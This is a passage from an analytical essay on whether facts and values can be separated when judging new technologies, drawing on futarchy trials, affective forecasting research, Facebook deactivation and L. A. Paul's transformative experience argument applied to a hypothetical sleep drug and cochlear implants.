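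The forecasters and the council each picked five projects and agreed on two. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the forecasters' projects gained about $32.5 million more than the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cutoff. The forecasters picked the two best performers and also the worst. They overestimated the gains by about $200 million, perhaps because they had no real money to lose.

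A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tested whether the grants had caused the growth. The apparent effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for each project's growth before the grants. The contest ranked projects by their expected growth with a grant. It did not subtract the growth expected without one, as Hanson's rule would, so it tended to favour projects that were going to grow anyway.

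This was a test of prediction, since everyone had accepted total value locked as the goal before trading began, but participants still had trouble with the definition. The forecasters ranked a project called Rocket Pool first and the council ranked it second, though its total stayed at zero. People had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself, which counted, with the use of its token elsewhere on the networks, which didn't. If a numerical goal for a 12-week contest can be this unclear, a definition of national welfare will need a lot of interpretation.

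### Why people mix facts and values

Outside such schemes, someone who has an opinion about nuclear power or nanotechnology judges both the facts and the values, and psychologists have found that the two judgments tend to be linked.

People who rate a technology's benefits as high tend to rate its risks as low, although many useful things are dangerous. Melissa Finucane and colleagues studied this pattern in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). In one experiment, participants rated a range of hazards, and the pattern was stronger among those under time pressure. In another, participants read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described only the benefits or only the risks, as either high or low. Participants who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks to be lower, although the text contained no information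 about risks. Texts about risks likewise changed judgments of benefits. The researchers concluded that people judge both risks and benefits from an overall good or bad feeling about a technology, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic.

The experiment weakens the asymmetry claim slightly less than it seems to. A rating of "risk" covers both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. So the study shows that one general attitude influences several judgments, but it doesn't isolate an effect of values on estimates of probability.

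In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. A questionnaire measured participants' cultural values, including how far they favoured hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility. Some participants received no information about nanotechnology, while others read two paragraphs of equal length, one on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. People with opposite values gave similar answers when they had received no information. Among those who read the paragraphs, about 86% of people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with about 23% of those who favoured equality and collective responsibility.

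Kahan's explanation is "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. His results show that giving everyone the same balanced facts will not bring them together. But the participants had to say whether benefits outweigh risks, which is partly a value judgment. An egalitarian who worries more than other people about companies profiting while workers bear the danger could believe the same forecasts and still answer differently. We can't tell from the study how much of the split came from legitimate differences like this.

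Hanson's own explanation is that people mix facts with values because they want to feel righteous and bond with their allies. Shared values do this better than shared facts, but an argument purely about values is uncomfortable, because an onlooker might see the two sides as equals who want different things. Adding some facts lets each side say that its opponents misunderstand global warming, or what children need, and that defeating them is therefore best for everyone. He thinks this is also why people resist prediction markets, which would produce estimates that nobody could adjust to suit the argument. One difficulty is that partisans who pick their facts selectively should welcome new sources of estimates, since they would have more to pick from.

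People also openly let their values influence their beliefs. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (2021), review experiments on what people think others ought to believe. In one, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence pointed to a high chance of divorce. Most agreed that the evidence pointed that way, yet they judged him more justified in believing that his chance of divorce was 0% than that it was 70%. In another, participants thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should be realistic about the odds, but that someone who had already opened one should be overconfident.

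Defenders of the asymmetry claim have a good reply to all of these findings. People's failure to separate two judgments doesn't show that the judgments are inseparable, just as common mistakes in long division don't show that it has no right answer. The divorce experiment even supports them, because participants had no trouble saying what the evidence indicated before they set it aside. Institutions can also help people keep the judgments separate, for example by giving speculators a reason to stop wishful thinking when it loses them money.

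The reply preserves the distinction between prediction and evaluation, but it gives less support to the claim that evaluation is easy. The people who define welfare in Hanson's scheme lose nothing if their feelings about a technology distort their judgment of its outcomes. And if people need special training or a betting market to keep the two judgments apart, neither judgment is as simple for them as the claim suggests.

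In *Hanson's Mistake*, Caplan responds to Hanson's remark that data won't change his students' opinions on health policy. Many studies do find, as Hanson admitted to Caplan, that beliefs about how the world works correlate with opinions about policy. But once researchers control for core values, those beliefs don't improve predictions of someone's policy opinions. Caplan infers that Hanson may well change his students' opinions, but will probably change their values in the process. In Caplan's experience, studying health economics can undermine the judgment that "You shouldn't put a price on human life".

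Caplan offers this as a teacher's impression, and Hanson could answer that such students held the judgment as a rule of thumb, not a basic value, and gave it up when they learned that a hospital with a limited budget saves fewer people if it spends without limit on each patient. That may be right, but it would be awkward for futarchy, because voters would often put rules of thumb into the welfare measure, believing them to be basic values, and would need to learn the facts to tell the difference.

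### How much evidence is enough

Some philosophers argue that facts and values are entangled even for someone who reasons without bias. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We rightly demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

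Suppose that wrongly declaring the sleep drug safe would do 9 units of harm, and wrongly withholding that declaration would do 1 unit. If *p* is the probability that the drug is safe, declaring it safe has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × 9, and withholding has an expected harm of *p* × 1. Declaring it safe is better only when *p* is above 0.9. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5. Two toxicologists who agree that *p* is 0.8 could therefore disagree about whether to say "the drug is safe", purely because they evaluate the errors differently.

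The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability, such as 0.8, and let someone else decide what to do about it. Market prices fit this reply well, since a price is an estimate that leaves the decision open. But whoever acts on the number still has to make a value judgment. MetaDAO's 3% margin is a judgment about how sure its members should be before changing course, and so is Hanson's requirement that a market "clearly" favour a policy. One test he suggests is whether the price difference stays at least twice as large as the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers for two consecutive weeks. A high threshold protects against bad new policies but also blocks some good ones, and a country would need to evaluate both errors before choosing it.

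Jeffrey's reply works less well for the judgments experts make before they reach a final probability. Douglas argues in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* that experts constantly have to judge which uncertainties are too small to mention, and that they cannot open all of these judgments to public inspection. Her earlier work gives the example of rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Anyone classifying a borderline slide risks either a false alarm or a missed cancer, and the probability that eventually reaches a regulator depends on many such decisions. A rigid rule wouldn't remove the judgment, since an expert would have had to choose the rule.

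Douglas compares an expert to a person who considers shouting "Fire!" in a building. People may get hurt rushing for the exits if there is no fire, or because the warning comes too late, so it would be reckless to speak without considering both risks. She still argues that values may only help an expert decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, and may not count as evidence. An expert who would hate to see a drug banned can't treat that as a reason to think it safe. Cusimano and Lombrozo find that scholars broadly agree on a similar limit. Values can help set how much evidence to demand before distributing a vaccine, but they should not influence whether scientists believe it works.

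If this reasoning holds, inductive risk is a bigger problem for prediction than for evaluation. Forecasters need some idea of which errors would be worst, so they cannot finish their work before anyone has thought about values. But a person who evaluates a known outcome takes its occurrence as given and has no evidence to weigh. Rudner's argument therefore undermines a strict division of labour but leaves the asymmetry claim mostly intact.

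### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some descriptions of outcomes also evaluate them, which can make it hard to separate the facts from the judgement. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". He contrasted them with thin concepts like "good" and "wrong", which give almost no information about what a thing is like. Whether an act is brutal depends on the facts, so a person can use the word incorrectly, but someone who calls an act brutal has normally also criticised it. Hilary Putnam emphasised the word "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian can write that a king was cruel and that his cruelty provoked rebellions. This looks like an ordinary causal explanation, but the historian has also criticised the king.

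If we describe the sleepless society by saying that employers exploit their night workers, we give part of the evaluation along with the facts. R. M. Hare argued, however, that we can split a thick concept into a neutral description and a separate attitude. "Cruel" might mean "causing deep suffering", plus disapproval. Similarly, we could replace "exploit" with the hourly wage, the length of the shifts, and what happens to people who refuse them.

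Putnam objected that the neutral half never quite matches the original word. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. And someone who corrupts a talented young person to keep them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious suffering. John McDowell had argued more generally that the things we call cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could pick out without understanding why people object to cruelty. If so, we could not write a neutral definition that works in new cases.

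The reply succeeds better for single cases than for general definitions. We can describe what one surgeon or one employer did without finding a neutral synonym for "cruel" or "exploit", by listing what happened in as much detail as anyone wants. A reader who dislikes our vocabulary can then evaluate the list. The writer still has to choose which facts to include, and will choose those that seem to matter, but a critic can always ask for more. To that extent, we can describe a known outcome without prejudging its value. The description will be longer, though, and readers will have to make the evaluation that a word like "exploit" would have supplied.

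A welfare measure has to cover cases nobody has seen yet, so it cannot be defined by a list of specific cases. Hanson's count of basic rights violations is an example. Suppose employers start dismissing people who won't take the sleep drug some years after it becomes legal. An official at the measuring agency will have to decide whether each dismissal violates a right, and speculators will have been betting on that decision.

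## Imagining life with a technology one has not used

A reader who knows the outward facts about the sleepless society, but has slept every night of her life, still has to predict how she would feel during an ordinary week there. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. Evaluators often have to do it because most descriptions of future technologies give only the outward facts.

Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, a review of the research, divides a forecast of feelings into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. According to the review, people predict the first part very accurately but make mistakes about the other three. A decision like the one about the sleep drug also depends on how good or bad each outcome is, so strength and duration matter too.

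### Projecting today's tastes

One source of error is that people imagine the future with their present tastes. Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually see which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They express this "projection bias" in a formula:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

Here *c* is what the person will consume or go through, such as a night awake. *s* is her state at that time, such as having taken the drug for a year, and *s′* is her state now. u(c, s) is how good the night will really be for her, u(c, s′) is how good it would be if her tastes stayed as they are, and ũ is how good she predicts it will be. The number *a* measures her bias, from 0, where she predicts correctly, to 1, where she expects her tastes not to change at all.

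Suppose a night awake will be worth 7 to her once she is used to it, but would be worth only 2 with her present tastes, and *a* is 0.4. She will predict (0.6 × 7) + (0.4 × 2) = 5. She correctly expects to grow fonder of her nights, but her forecast is 2 points too low. The error is always *a* times the gap between the two utilities, so for a given *a*, her error is largest for the technologies that would change her tastes the most.

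Loewenstein and his co-authors draw much of their evidence from more ordinary cases. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. When the snack was due just after lunch, 42% of people who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, compared with 26% of those who were full. When it was due late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry, the figures were 78% and 56%. If we treat these percentages as utilities, they imply an *a* of about 0.3 for the after-lunch snack and 0.4 for the afternoon one. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that people misjudge even hunger, which they have felt nearly every day.

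Owning something also changes how much people value it. In another experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The experimenters rewarded each group for guessing the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups expected a gap but underestimated it. People who don't have a technology may therefore underestimate how much they would mind giving it up, which would make a trial of the sleep drug harder to end than its planners expect.

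The bias also makes sales figures doubtful evidence that a product is good for its buyers. Enthusiasm for a durable product varies from day to day, and shoppers who expect their current level of enthusiasm to last will overvalue the product when that level is high and undervalue it when it is low. Because buying a product is usually easier than getting rid of it, Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people with several chances to buy will on average buy too much.

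The researchers know of one possible exception to the rule that people at least correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but they tend to become more irritated by it. Someone evaluating a city full of delivery drones could therefore make a mistake that the formula doesn't allow for. The formula also doesn't predict how tastes will change, and the researchers admit that a single value of *a* is too simple, since a person may foresee thirst better than addiction.

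### Attending to what would be different

A forecast can also go wrong because of what the forecaster is thinking about. For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, overall and in 11 specific respects, on a scale from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student who shared their values and interests but attended one of the other universities. Midwestern students expected Californians to be more satisfied overall by 0.57 points, and Californian students expected a difference of 0.64. The actual difference was 0.01 points after adjusting for the make-up of the groups.

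The students were right that Californians liked their weather more. Californians rated their climate 2.35 points higher than Midwesterners rated theirs, and the students who had to imagine the difference put it at 3.12 and 2.45. But they wrongly supposed that climate would make much difference to satisfaction with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this the focusing illusion. When people judge a whole while attending to one part, they give that part too much weight. Someone comparing the two regions thinks about sunshine because that is where they differ, but people living in California are more likely to be thinking about money, exams and friends.

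Any question about a new technology can lead people into the same mistake, because it draws their attention to the one thing that would change. Someone imagining the sleepless society pictures the nights, but people living in it would spend much of their time thinking about their children or their lunch. Schkade and Kahneman had a similar problem in mind when they designed the study. They wanted to know how well people can judge the effect of a changed climate on future generations.

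Nobody in the study moved house, so it doesn't show how a newcomer to California would have felt. The focusing illusion may also explain less in other settings. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which healthy people estimated the quality of life of people with serious illnesses. Prompting them to think about the rest of a patient's life lowered their estimates, whereas the focusing illusion implies they should have risen. Prompting them to think about how people adapt sometimes brought their estimates closer to what patients report.

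Exaggeration doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the government judging the sleep drug doubled both of its values, to +20 and −10, the expected value would rise from +1 to +2 and the answer would still be yes. The decision can go wrong when people exaggerate one outcome more than the other, or compare the expected value with something they have not exaggerated, such as the price of the drug.

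### Judging a life from outside and from memory

Researchers studying illness can compare outsiders' guesses about a condition with reports from people who live with it. For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues recruited 49 people with kidney failure who were on dialysis, which meant a machine filtered their blood three times a week for about three hours each time. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, about every 90 minutes for most of them, and asked about their current mood. Afterwards, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life, imagined living it, and estimated how much of the time they would spend in each of five moods. The table gives the averages, on a scale from −2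 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant).

| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate for a typical week, made afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining the dialysis patient's life | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The patients' recorded moods were nearly as good as those of the healthy people, and the difference was not statistically significant. The healthy people expected to feel bad on average in a life that the patients found fairly pleasant, so they were wrong even about whether the feeling would be good or bad. A poor description can't explain this, because the patients gave almost the same estimates for the described life as for their own. The patients overestimated how good they would feel if they had never been ill. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16, but healthy people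 recorded an average of 0.83.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, although most of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire and reported similar moods. A person who has been ill for years might also call a moment "very pleasant" when a healthy person would rate it lower. Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, but *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test of the idea with two other illnesses, diabetes and emphysema. Before rating one of these, patients and healthy people rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients used the scale much as the healthy people did, but they ranked their own illness as less severe relative to the other items.

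Outsiders can also underestimate how bad an unfamiliar condition is. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with pain rated it as worse than people without it did. They had expected outsiders to underestimate conditions that have no clear outward sign. Many of the soft impacts of technology, such as a weaker ability to concentrate, are equally hard to see from outside, so people may underestimate those too. Some of the disagreement between patients and non-patients may not be error. *It must be awful for them*, a paper on how people rate health conditions, suggests that the two groups may be judging from different reference points. A healthy person would then rate dialysis as a fall from good health, while a patient would take life on dialysis as the starting point.

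An obvious remedy is to ask people who have lived both with and without the technology. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since reversed the operation for 100 of them, restoring normal bowel function. The researchers also surveyed 567 members of the public, and measured how much everyone valued life with a colostomy by asking how much of their lifespan they would give up to avoid it. Former patients valued that life much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did.

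Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their experience and may have been applying a theory about how colostomies affect people's lives. But Loewenstein and colleagues note that people adapt less well when they are unsure whether a condition is permanent, so patients who could hope for a reversal may have spent the whole time waiting for it. Their low ratings could then be right about their own lives. Under either explanation, having lived with a colostomy did not settle what life with one is worth. People who remember the world before mobile phones are in a similar position, and their opinion of that world may come as much from theory as from memory.

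Even a perfect forecast of people's feelings would not be enough to complete the evaluation. Loewenstein and Ubel report a study in which colostomy patients imagined that they had ten years left and said how much of that time they would give up to live the rest without the colostomy. The median answer was 18 months, or 15% of the time, although the patients' moods were similar to other people's. In another study, participants did an exercise that reminded them how their feelings about past events had faded. The exercise had previously led people to give higher estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg, but it did not significantly change how much lifespan participants would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that measures of mood leave out, such as what they can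 do and whether their lives have meaning. So an evaluator who knew exactly how cheerful the sleepless would be could not simply use that figure as V(o).

### How large the errors are

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that the usual way of testing how well people forecast their feelings makes them look less accurate than they are. Researchers typically have participants imagine an event, such as an election victory, and ask how happy they will be "in general" some days afterwards. They later ask how happy the participants are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine's team suspected that people take the first question to mean how they will feel when they are thinking about the event. If so, they predict their feelings while thinking about the event but later report their general happiness.

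The team tested this with the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how happy they would be just after an Obama victory, on a scale from 1 to 9. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 and McCain's about 3, whether they were asked about their happiness in general or their happiness about the result. In the days after the election, students who reported their happiness in general gave less extreme ratings than they had predicted, and McCain's supporters were much happier than they had expected to be. Students who reported their happiness about the result had predicted it almost correctly. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general.

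The 0.89 slightly overstates the forecasters' skill. The sample combined pleased supporters of one candidate with disappointed supporters of the other, so knowing only which side each student was on would have been enough to predict much of the variation. The evidence that people misread the question is more convincing. When Levine and colleagues asked another group of students the general question and then what they had taken it to mean, between 75% and 81% chose the narrower meaning, depending on the wording of the options. In a study of exam grades, the team added two questions to make the difference clear. With those questions, students predicted an average happiness of 5.14 after a disappointing grade, up from 4.33 without them, and 7.38 after a surprisingly good one, down from 8.44.

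Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, defended the older findings of impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. They argued that the statistical review of earlier research that Levine's team had added to its experiments omitted many contrary studies, used a faulty classification, miscoded some results and pooled conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Levine's team replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that making the exclusions and corrections its critics wanted did not change the pattern of results.

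This dispute matters less for judging technologies than one might expect. Both sides accept that people overestimate how far an event will change their feelings in general, and those are the feelings an evaluator needs to know about, because most people with a technology spend most of their time thinking about something else. If Levine's team is right, better questions would remove part of the error with little effort. But the criticism applies less to the dialysis study, because its participants estimated how much of the time they would spend in each mood, which is hard to mistake for a question about how they would feel while thinking about dialysis. Levine's experiments also concerned familiar events, elections and exams, and participants reported their feelings within about a week. Students who can predict their reaction to a grade may still be unable to predict how they would feel over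 ten years without sleep.

### A month without Facebook

Researchers can take away a technology that people already use and see whether its value to them changes. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers randomly chose some of the 61% who would accept less than $102, paid them to stay off Facebook until just after the 2018 midterm elections, and compared them with a control group who were not paid to leave.

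Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views, and their reported well-being rose by a modest 0.09 standard deviations. After the four weeks, they asked for up to 14% less money than the control group to stay off for another four, and they kept using Facebook less in the following weeks.

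Projection bias would explain why people asked for less money to stay off Facebook after a month without it. Habitual users imagine the month as if their current cravings would last, and so ask for too much at first. But the month may also have weakened the habit, in which case the original price could have fairly reflected how hard the first weeks would be for someone who still had it. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

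The 14% change is not large. People who had tried life without Facebook, and felt slightly better for it, still wanted most of the original price to stay off it. The two measures of value conflict here, as they do for colostomy patients who report normal moods but would give up months of life to be rid of the condition. The study also provides little evidence about a society without Facebook, since the participants' friends mostly stayed on it, or about the most attached users, who had asked for too much money to take part.

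### Simulating technologies that do not exist yet

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating technologies that nobody has yet, since researchers cannot study these by taking them away from users. Researchers would recruit people, place them in a simulated future, randomly assign them to different versions of it, such as ones with different regulations, and measure what they say and do. They offer this method as a way out of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used and the technology is hard to change afterward. They suggest that if psychologists had tested a mock social network before real ones existed, they might have noticed users comparing themselves with luckier people and dwelling on moral outrage.

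The simplest simulation is a written description. More elaborate ones use pictures, mock apps or virtual reality. In one experiment, participants took orders from a robot boss whose decisions the experimenters secretly controlled. Other researchers have built habitats that imitate life on Mars. Researchers hope that people who have less to imagine will react more like real users.

The best-known example is the authors' own work on driverless cars. Starting in 2016, they asked people what a car should do in an unavoidable crash if it had to spare some road users at the expense of others. As citizens, participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred cars that put their passengers first. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world, which differed between cultures.

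This is useful to regulators because it shows that people may not buy the cars whose rules they approve of. But it concerns what people want from such cars now, and is little evidence of how they would feel after years of living among them. It also leaves open whether people's preferences as citizens or as customers should count. Rahwan and colleagues credit the research with informing policy and note that driverless taxis were running in San Francisco by 2024, but they don't report whether passengers there behaved as the earlier participants had said they would.

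They acknowledge that the method has weaknesses. Participants may not react as future users would, partly because people are poor at predicting their own emotions, and some experiences may be impossible to imagine beforehand. The experimenters may also simulate the wrong technology. Twenty years ago, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve people's minds, but the field then developed in another direction. Society may also change before the technology arrives, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. More realistic simulations can reduce only the first problem, and they may lead participants to give answers that fit the experimenters' own vision of the future.

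Rahwan and his co-authors therefore advise researchers to choose technologies that exist at least as a small prototype and have moderate effects that appear quickly. They would test whether people accept parents choosing embryos for certain traits, but not how such choices would change the stigma attached to those traits over time. They think treatments that extended life by centuries would be too disruptive to study well. This advice is sensible, but it excludes many of the outcomes that are hardest to imagine, as well as most of the ways people adapt to a technology. Every patient in the dialysis study had been on the treatment for at least three months, whereas an experiment that lasts an afternoon can only measure people's first reactions.

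The sleep drug would be especially hard to simulate. Rahwan and his co-authors say that for drugs that enhance the mind, a written description has sometimes been the only feasible simulation. Volunteers could spend all night in a convincing replica of a city at four in the morning, but without the drug they would mostly experience being tired.

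## Outcomes that must be lived to be understood

A better simulation might help people imagine the sleepless city, because they already know what it is like to be awake at four in the morning. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that simulations can't help with some outcomes, because people can only learn what those outcomes are like by living them. If she is right, someone could know for certain what a technology would lead to and still be unable to evaluate it.

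### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the argument to the decision to have a first child. It has five steps:

1. Some experiences teach a person what they are like, and she cannot learn this in any other way.
2. If she chooses by asking what an outcome would be like for her, its value depends on what it is like.
3. So she cannot assign that value before the experience, however complete the outward description.
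4. To choose rationally by comparing expected values, she needs at least a rough value for each outcome.
5. So she cannot choose rationally on the basis of what she thinks the outcome would be like.

Paul supports the first step with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Philosophers dispute what this implies about the mind, but Paul needs only the claim that Mary could not have known beforehand whether seeing red would delight or terrify her. Even if Mary had somehow known that it would frighten her, she would not have known how intense the fear would be.

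Paul's everyday example, borrowed from David Lewis, is Vegemite. A visitor to Australia who has tasted nothing like it could list two outcomes, "delicious" and "disgusting", but wouldn't know how delicious or how disgusting it would be. Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help either. To pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for example, she would need to know how bad the outcomes are. In the formula for expected value, she couldn't fill in V(o) even if P(o|a) were 1.

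Paul allows that a person may still guess correctly without good grounds. She also allows that other considerations can settle a choice. If the Australian tourist board paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, a visitor could rationally accept without knowing how it tastes.

### Learning something new and becoming different

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have known without having it. She calls it personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. An experience can be either without the other, but Paul uses "transformative experience" for those that are both. Tasting Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative, while Paul thinks having a child is both for most people.

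After an epistemic change, an evaluator will know an outcome's value that she cannot know now, whereas a personal change may leave her with two values for the same outcome. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, imagines someone who cares more about time with friends than time with family, and who knows that becoming a parent would reverse this. Parenthood would also give her more time with family and less with friends. It would make her life worse by her present values and better by the values she would then have. She can foresee all of this and still not know which assessment to use.

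### Cochlear implants

Paul says her argument covers the choice to get a cochlear implant. An implant picks up sound through a microphone and sends electrical signals to the auditory nerve, bypassing the damaged part of the inner ear. In 2010 John Niparko and colleagues reported on 188 American children who had received an implant before age five. Over three years, the children's spoken language improved more than their earlier scores predicted, and it improved faster in those who had received the implant younger. On average, the children with implants still lagged behind hearing children.

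The device does not restore ordinary hearing. Endeavors' *Moments of Clarity* (2020) describes a clinical trial participant in his sixties who has an implant in one ear and a hearing aid in the other. He can repeat a sentence when he hears one voice, but he becomes less sure as other voices join in.

Paul's argument applies much more to some recipients than to others. *The COACH Trial* (University of Nottingham, 2022) is the protocol for a randomised trial, funded by the manufacturer Cochlear Ltd, that compares implants with hearing aids in adults with severe hearing loss. Its outcomes include mood and quality of life, according to the trial registry ISRCTN. Another trial, LUCIA, led by researchers at Addenbrooke's Hospital and the University of Cambridge, accepts only people who became deaf later in life. These people remember hearing, so they have some idea of what they might regain, whereas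 an adult who has been deaf from birth has no such memory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that deaf children ideally receive cochlear implants very young, usually before they are three, so their parents have to choose for them. Most deaf children have hearing parents. Members of Deaf communities, who capitalize the word to refer to a shared language and culture, often see the choice differently.

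The two groups could agree about the risks of surgery and the likely progress in speech and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Hearing parents know what it is like to hear a grandmother's voice and may think of deafness as a life without such things. Deaf adults may think of the implant as taking a child away from a life they know, talking in sign language among people who don't regard them as impaired. If Paul is right, neither group can say what the other life is worth to the people living it.

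Some reasons for and against implants don't depend on what deaf or hearing life feels like. Parents may want their child to share the family's language, while Deaf adults may want their own language and community to survive. They may also disagree about the remedy. Someone who thinks deaf people are worse off mainly because schools and employers cater for the hearing can conclude that the schools and employers should change. Disputes over implants also involve factual questions, such as how well a child can learn both to sign and to speak.

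The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends a general view of disability that supports the Deaf position. Her *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009) argues that a disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature, although having one may be a harm in a restricted sense. Carter's *Minority Minds* explains that these claims are compatible because, on Barnes's view, a disabled body is merely different from the norm but can frustrate some life plans and suit others. Losing one's hearing could therefore be a real loss for a violinist, while another person might experience it as a gain. Barnes applies this account only to physical disabilities.

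In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people say, and stresses that many of them value the disability itself, not just themselves in spite of it. They hold pride marches and make art about disability, and some reject the idea of a cure. Sceptics may suspect that these people have come to like what was available to them (adaptive preferences). But hearing people have also grown used to their own lives, so sceptics need a further reason to distrust only disabled people.

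The testimony of a woman deaf from birth is good evidence of how well her own life is going. But if Paul is right, she is no better placed than hearing parents to compare it with the hearing life she never had. Paul's argument therefore gives hearing people reason to be less confident in pitying the deaf, but it does not establish that deafness is a mere difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that parents might be able to choose either option without harming anyone, because a child who grows up in one community cannot assign a value to life in the other. That reason seems insufficient. A child whose parents never gave him access to any language, signed or spoken, could not assign a value to life with language either, and they would clearly have harmed him.

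### What satisfied recipients can show

Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that we may not be able to find out whether a transformative technology is good by giving it to some people at random and seeing whether they are glad. They imagine an experiment in which a vampire bites a randomly chosen half of a group of students. Beforehand, only a few of the students like the idea of becoming vampires. Afterwards, all the bitten students say that their lives are richer and that they would never go back, while the other students' preferences haven't changed. The bite replaced the bitten students' preferences, so it would be a mistake to conclude that most students had secretly wanted to be vampires all along.

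We know this about vampires because the story stipulates it. In a more realistic example, students randomly assigned to an economics course become more selfish on average. The course may have changed what they care about, or it may have helped them act on what they had always wanted. A trial can show that the course caused the difference, but not which explanation is right, because both predict the same result. Asking the students doesn't settle it either. Those who say the course opened their eyes may have been indoctrinated, and those who say it changed them may be unwilling to admit that they used to be foolish. Sorting the students by how selfish they were at the start would only give a more detailed estimate of the same effect.

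Paul and Healy add that a control group should show what the treated people would have been like without the treatment. They argue that if the treatment replaces people's core preferences, the groups no longer match and the comparison is no longer informative. This seems too strong, because random assignment still shows how satisfied the treated people would have said they were without the treatment. But researchers can no longer tell whether people got more of what they wanted or came to want something different.

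Paul and Healy write about how scientists identify causes, but anyone deciding whether to accept a treatment faces the same difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people take the sleep drug in a trial. Only 200 liked the idea beforehand, but a year later 900 are glad they took it. That figure could be the same whether the drug gave them time for things they already cared about or made them care more about work and less about rest. In the first case, a newcomer who cares about the same things has good reason to take it. In the second, she can infer that she would probably be satisfied too, but by a standard she doesn't hold and may dislike.

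Researchers could reduce the problem by having participants write down in advance what they hope to gain. A woman who wanted evenings with her children and now has them is better off by her earlier standard, whatever else has changed. This works less well for benefits nobody could have described beforehand, which matter most to Paul's argument.

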